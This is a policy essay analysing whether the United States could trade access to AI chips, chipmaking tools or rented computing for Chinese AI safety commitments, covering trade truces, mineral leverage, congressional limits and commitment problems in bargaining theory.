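The United States has already traded away some of its technology restrictions, though not for AI commitments. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China agreed to pause its latest controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, and to buy at least 25 million tons of soybeans a year for three years. The United States agreed to roll back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies and to halve a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, from 20 to 10 percent. These terms come from the White House's account, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

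Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China that December and asked for a quarter of the revenue. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks that China's rare-earth controls had "spooked" Washington into a technological détente. If he is right, Washington allowed the sales partly to keep relations with China calm.

The returns were modest even on those terms. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reported in May that no H200s had reached the ten approved buyers and that Chinese rare-earth exports were still about 50 percent below pre-restriction levels. The Beijing summit produced no signed document on AI.

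This experience suggests that offering H200s gives Washington little leverage. It doesn't prove that chips can't be traded for AI commitments, because there is no public sign that Washington asked for any in exchange for the H200. Andrade draws on the political scientist William Norris, who sets three conditions for economic pressure to work: the target must need the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, it must have no similar product to turn to, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept.

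American chips meet the first condition, since Nvidia is thriving almost without the Chinese market. They only partly meet the second, because Beijing would rather have its companies use Huawei's chips. EUV lithography machines would meet it almost fully, since only ASML sells them. Whether a deal met the third would depend on the commitment. Beijing could stop its labs from publishing a few dangerous models without serious harm to its AI policy, but a cap on training would threaten the whole policy. Washington would probably have to offer chipmaking tools as well as chips to have any chance of getting such a cap.

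US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said during the September summit that the American side had removed export controls that are "national security issues" from the trade talks.

### Critical minerals as counter-leverage

China can press for looser chip controls by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The ban was retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony.

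Beijing added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during the tariff war, and widened them that October. The Straits Times credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down. The United States is trying to develop other sources, but new mines and processing plants take years to build.

China's minerals make a deal trading chips for AI safety commitments less likely, because Beijing can offer minerals such as gallium instead, without restricting its own AI. American officials may also prefer gallium, since a missed shipment can stop a factory, while the lack of a safety commitment may have no visible effect for years. If Washington insisted on AI commitments in exchange for chips, Beijing could restrict mineral exports again.

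China has suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals but kept the power to reimpose it. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that general licensing requirements remain, as does a separate ban on exports to American military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who calls the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

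The wider trade truce expires earlier, on 10 January. Bessent announced that date in September, when he and He Lifeng postponed the original deadline of 10 November. Bessent said they had met to see whether they "could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). If the truce lapsed, American tariff relief and China's pause on additional rare-earth controls would end too, but the suspension of the gallium ban would last another 17 days.

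In late November the two governments were still negotiating an extension. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A bigger deal would be an obvious way to combine chips, minerals and AI commitments, but with so little time left, another short extension seems more likely.

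### What Congress would allow

A president can ease the chip controls without a vote in Congress, because BIS issues the rules and the licences. Trump did this with the H200. Congress is now trying to limit that discretion.

Lau and colleagues report that the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Other proposals would let Congress review and possibly block chip sales that the administration has already approved, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced the plan to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill in July.

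Support for these bills grew in November. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to replace him in January, both support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

Two bills, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, could rule out much of what Washington might offer. The first would remove newer chips from any bargain. A president could presumably still allow sales of older chips to China, but Beijing has mostly refused those. The MATCH Act would tighten allied controls on chipmaking tools, which China would probably value most.

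*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, argues against the bills by recalling a 1998 law he voted for. The law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Two years after Congress passed it, the Clinton administration still offered to resume processing satellite licences in return for China's missile promise. A strict licensing rule can therefore leave a president something to trade, unlike a permanent ban.

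The Congress elected in November will probably be harder to deal with than the present one. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would have no chance of finding that many on most subjects, but the Chip Security Act passed its House committee with no votes against. Putting chip rules in the defence bill would also make them harder for the president to veto.

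Members of Congress are more open to talking with China than to loosening export controls in exchange for commitments. After the May summit, Semafor asked three senators about an AI dialogue. Republican James Lankford supported one, Democrat Andy Kim was open to it, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted and feared it would steal intellectual property. In September, Kim joined fellow Senate Democrats Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren in pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

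William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Beijing senses "a storm coming" once the new Congress meets. That gives China a reason to settle with Trump quickly, but also to offer him little, since Congress might soon forbid whatever he promised. A formal treaty would be harder to undo but would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

Congress could instead add an exception to the ban that would allow specified chip sales once the president certified that China had kept particular promises, such as blocking the publication of models that failed an agreed test. Beijing would then know which promises it had to keep to get the chips, and Congress would already have agreed to the terms. In 1985, Congress attached a similar condition to the nuclear trade agreement with China, and it took twelve years for a president to make the certification.

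## Whether chip access and Chinese commitments can be taken back on equal terms

Suppose Congress approved an exchange of chips for Chinese promises, and the deal collapsed three years later. China could drop its promises in a day and would still have the chips. Beijing has a similar worry about Washington, which could reimpose its controls just as quickly and would still know what American inspectors had learned in China.

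### What each side would keep

Most of a chip's use comes after the sale, whereas a promise is useful only while China keeps it. Suppose American companies deliver 100 units of chips at the start of each of three years, each unit works for five years, and the deal ends after year 3.

| Units in use | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
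| If China bought the chips | 100 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| If China rented them | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The purchased chips would provide 1,500 unit-years of computing, 900 of them (60 percent) after the deal had ended.

Chipmaking tools would be even harder to take back than chips. They last longer, and a supplier cannot take back the skills people learn by using them, though it can withdraw its service engineers.

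The United States would also keep some of the benefit of China's commitments after they ended. If Chinese labs had held back dangerous models for three years, software companies would have had that time to fix the weaknesses such models could exploit. But some Chinese breaches, such as publishing a dangerous model, would also be irreversible.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of "lopsided deals" in which Washington gave away valuable technology for "illusory trade concessions". It was writing about other countries, but a large sale to China in return for promises about future conduct would carry the same risk.

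### Whether chips age too quickly for this to matter

China would still gain from keeping the chips if they became outdated sooner than the five years assumed in the example. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) says that owners replace their chips every three to four years. With a four-year life, half of the computing would still come after the deal ended, and with a three-year life, a third would.

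Those replacement times also come from a market where owners can buy better chips. A Chinese company that Washington had just cut off would have good reason to run its old chips until they broke.

Old chips lose value relative to new ones, but if each unit in the example became 30 percent less useful every year, 41 percent of its total usefulness would still come after the deal ended. If its usefulness halved every year, 27 percent would still come after that point.

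Old chips also seem to stay useful. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, note that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s. They also think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips it had imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023. If so, DeepSeek was still using those chips to train leading Chinese models about two years after Washington stopped allowing China to buy them.

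How long American chips keep their value in China also depends on what Huawei can make. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing did not expect Huawei to have a chip as capable as the H200 in use until 2028. That estimate may be a year too late, because Huawei now plans to release a chip with about the same processing speed in early 2027, though producing it in large numbers will take longer.

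The objection is strongest for frontier training, where a developer competes with rivals who have the newest hardware. It is much weaker if the aim is to stop models from reaching a fixed level of danger, because better algorithms let old chips do more. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a chip delivered in year 1 could do in year 4 what would have taken 27 such chips in year 1.

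### What China could not recover

American policy has changed often enough to make Beijing's worry reasonable. Within twenty months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, cleared the stronger H200 and restricted rented computing power. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Chinese officials learned from the H20 episode not to build their AI industry on a chip whose supply Washington could cut off as soon as Chinese companies used it well.

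Several of these changes favoured China, but they were not dependable. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that some American officials saw the Nvidia and AMD revenue deals as a sign of a vacuum in government, which had left technology policy towards China "at the whim of the president". The National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise, a situation one former official compared to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists".

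The H200 rule gives China no lasting right to buy the chips. CNAS (2026) calls it a statement of current policy that the administration can change at any time. CNAS worried that the administration would approve still better chips, but it could equally stop approving any.

The remote access rule went further because it covered existing rentals as well as new ones. Even chips installed abroad long ago can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

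If Washington broke a deal, China could not reverse at least two losses. American officials would still know where its data centres were, which companies supplied Huawei and how many chips SMIC could make. And if Chinese companies had bought American chips instead of Huawei's for three years, Huawei would have lost the revenue and experience from those sales. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, says that large H200 purchases could also give Chinese developers less reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

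Beijing already caps chip imports to limit the harm to Huawei. It has no similar way to limit the harm from disclosure, so inspections would probably be the harder concession.

The durability of chips worries Washington but gives Beijing some reassurance. If the United States broke the deal after year 3, China would still have 300 units to use while Huawei caught up. A design that made chips easier for Washington to take back would therefore also remove China's protection against an American reversal.

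### The commitment problem

Political scientists have studied this difficulty mainly as a cause of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that states can still fail to settle because of a commitment problem, meaning that neither can bind itself to keep the agreement.

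Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings do not help, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate.

A state that would gain by breaking an agreement later cannot make its promise believable just by being sincere now. Talks that helped American and Chinese officials understand each other better would not solve this problem, because the gunslingers face it even though they understand each other perfectly. Neither misunderstanding nor suspicion causes it.

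Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid changes in power are what usually cause these failures. Suppose that a war would destroy a share *d* of whatever two states are arguing over, and that one state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, they will fail to reach a settlement when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a state that is growing weaker prefers to fight now only when its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. It fights because the rival cannot credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger.

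Failed chip talks would lead to continued controls rather than war, but Powell's argument also covers domestic conflicts such as coups, where one side can use power to secure its share before its position weakens. By analogy, Washington can secure its position by keeping the controls, and *d* is what the two countries lose by having no deal. That loss may be fairly small, since Nvidia is doing well without much Chinese business and Beijing has been turning away Nvidia's chips. If *d* were only 5 percent, a shift in power of just over 5 percentage points would prevent a deal.

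Chips create a further difficulty because they are a source of power. Powell describes the same problem with territory such as the Golan Heights, where conceding today weakens a state in later negotiations. He reports a finding from Fearon's later work that states can still make a long series of such concessions without fighting, as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Agreement breaks down when a small concession causes a large jump in power, as when one side gains a mountain pass.

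A few thousand chips would barely change the balance of power between the United States and China. Enough chips for a frontier training run might shift it more, as ceding a strategic mountain pass would. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's theory to the most extreme case, in which one state is about to develop superintelligence, and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

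### When future deliveries are worth more than cheating

If China broke a promise, Washington could respond by stopping chip deliveries. Whether that threat would work depends on how much China expected to gain from future chips. The numbers below are again only illustrative.

Say that each year's delivery is worth 10 to China, and that China values a delivery next year at 0.8 of the same delivery today. Economists call this 0.8 a discount factor. All future deliveries are then worth:

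10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.8³ + … = 10 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 40

If China could gain 30 by breaking its promise, for example by letting a lab win foreign users with a model China had agreed to withhold, it would do better to keep the deal. Chips already in China don't affect this comparison, because China keeps them either way.

Now let Chinese chips replace a share *s* of the value that future American deliveries would bring. The deal holds only while:

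40 × (1 − s) ≥ 30

So *s* must not exceed 0.25. Once Chinese chips could replace more than a quarter of the value, cheating would pay.

Nobody has measured *s*. It differs from Huawei's share of the Chinese market, which is high partly because Beijing keeps American chips out. Extra American chips would still be valuable as long as Huawei cannot meet demand at home. But *s* is probably rising, and American policy is partly responsible. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

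Beijing is also willing to accept worse products for years while a domestic supplier improves. Brookings notes that China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market while its own network, UnionPay, developed. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024.

The deal could fail well before Huawei caught up. If China expected to need American chips for only three more years, the remaining deliveries would be worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12, or about 19.5. That is less than 30, so China would do better to cheat immediately.

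American unreliability weakens the threat in the same way. The discount factor of 0.8 could represent a 20 percent chance each year that Washington stops deliveries whatever China does. If Beijing put that chance at 30 percent, future deliveries would be worth only about 23, and China would again have reason to cheat. The deal in this example can survive a yearly risk of up to 25 percent, but after the reversals of 2025 and 2026, a Chinese official could easily expect a higher one.

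Similarly, the United States would keep delivering chips only if it valued future Chinese restraint more than the advantage of cutting China off. If American officials concluded that Beijing would withhold dangerous models even without the chips, they would lose little by stopping deliveries, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt their promise to continue.

### Smaller deliveries

Fearon's result about gradual concessions suggests delivering chips in small instalments, each after China has kept its promises for a set period. Neither side would then have much at risk at any one time.

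The sales Washington has allowed so far are much too large for this. McGuire estimates that one million H200s, about what he expected the January rule to permit, would increase the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. They would also be enough for the world's largest AI data centre.

However, smaller deliveries give China less reason to keep its commitments. If the yearly delivery in the example were worth 5 instead of 10, all future deliveries would be worth 20, and the threat of stopping them would no longer outweigh a gain of 30. Each instalment has to be small enough that Washington can accept losing it, but the whole series has to be valuable enough that China wants to keep it. There may be no size that meets both conditions, especially if China can gain a lot from a single breach.

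John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed a way to stop and restart chip sales automatically. The United States would approve exports only while it had at least ten times China's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and Tan prefer a looser ratio, perhaps eight or nine to one.

A published formula might reassure Beijing that sales did not depend on the president's discretion. But this one would penalise China for making more chips, even if it had kept every promise. It also requires an estimate of Chinese computing power, and Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that an error in an annual estimate could lead the US to wrongly approve or block a year's orders. For a chips-for-safety deal, tying each delivery to an agreed test of China's conduct, such as whether its labs had published a prohibited model, would make more sense.

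### Rental instead of sale

RAND recommends renting computing power to China through American cloud companies. It notes that a chip is "gone forever" once sold, but these companies can shut off access at any time, and each renewal gives Washington a chance to negotiate.

Rental would also make the penalty for cheating take effect much faster. If deliveries of 100 units a year had gone on for five years, China would have 500 units in use. It would still have 400 the next year if sales then stopped, but none if rentals stopped.

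But Beijing has learned to distrust access that Washington can end immediately. Chinese labs would also have to put their data and models on American companies' machines. They might accept this for ordinary commercial work, but probably not for their most important models.

Ending a rental would not take back everything either. The customer would lose the computing power but keep any model it had trained and whose weights it had copied to its own machines. Rental is therefore easiest to reverse when customers use it to run models rather than train them.

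In November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to chips, the easiest form of access to withdraw, while its rules still allowed sales of H200s, which it could not take back. BIS said it wanted to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. That made sense for stopping evasion through foreign data centres, but it makes little sense to treat the two alike in a deal with China.

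The rule still allows a deal based on renting chips. BIS could license large rentals one year at a time as long as China kept specific promises, or Chinese companies could rent chips inside the United States, where American companies could end access most easily. Beijing would want a long notice period before any cutoff, but the longer the notice, the less Washington would gain from renting chips instead of selling them.

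### Chips that need renewed permission

Engineers could design chips to stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed, making a sold chip more like a rented one. After the dispute over alleged backdoors in the H20, Beijing would hardly accept a licence that Washington alone controlled. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body to set a trusted design and oversee production.

Even if both governments trusted the device, they would have to decide what happened when they disagreed. If the chips stopped unless both sides approved a renewal, Washington could shut down Chinese data centres by refusing. If the chips kept running until both sides agreed to stop them, Beijing could break its promises and veto the shutdown.

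A compromise would be to let the chips run at reduced speed during a dispute, or for a fixed number of months. That would limit the damage either government could do, but both would still have to accept some risk from the other.

### Exchanging things that neither side can take back

The two governments could also agree to take irreversible steps at the same time. For example, China could hand over the production records of one chip factory on the day Washington delivered a shipment of chips. If the deal ended the next morning, each side would keep what it had received.

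Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give up some sources of its future power because this makes its promises easier to believe. In a chip deal, China could give inspectors old or smuggled chips to destroy and receive newer ones at monitored sites in return. Its total computing power could still grow, but inspectors could count more of it.

Such exchanges work for goods and information that one side can hand over once. They don't work for a promise not to publish dangerous models, because China cannot deliver ten years of restraint in advance. The two governments would also find it hard to agree on how many H200s to trade for a factory's records.

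### Outside guarantors

An outside enforcer could hold the United States and China to their commitments, but no institution has that kind of power over them. Both can veto enforcement by the UN Security Council. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan matter to the chip supply, but Beijing would not regard them as neutral. Chatham House observes that American or Chinese companies own most large AI infrastructure, so controls on it last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

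A third country, perhaps Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, could host the chips and rent them to Chinese companies under agreed rules. But BIS already regulates American chips in foreign data centres, and China's new decrees threaten companies that obey foreign restrictions. If the deal broke down, the host could face penalties from both the United States and China.

An outside body could be more useful for establishing who broke the deal first. If Washington stopped chip deliveries or China resumed publishing models, each would claim that the other had already violated the agreement. A panel chosen by both governments in advance could examine the evidence and report within a few weeks. It couldn't force either side to comply, but it would make it harder for Washington to blame a new president's change of policy on a Chinese violation, or for Beijing to blame a lab's model release on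 a delayed chip shipment.
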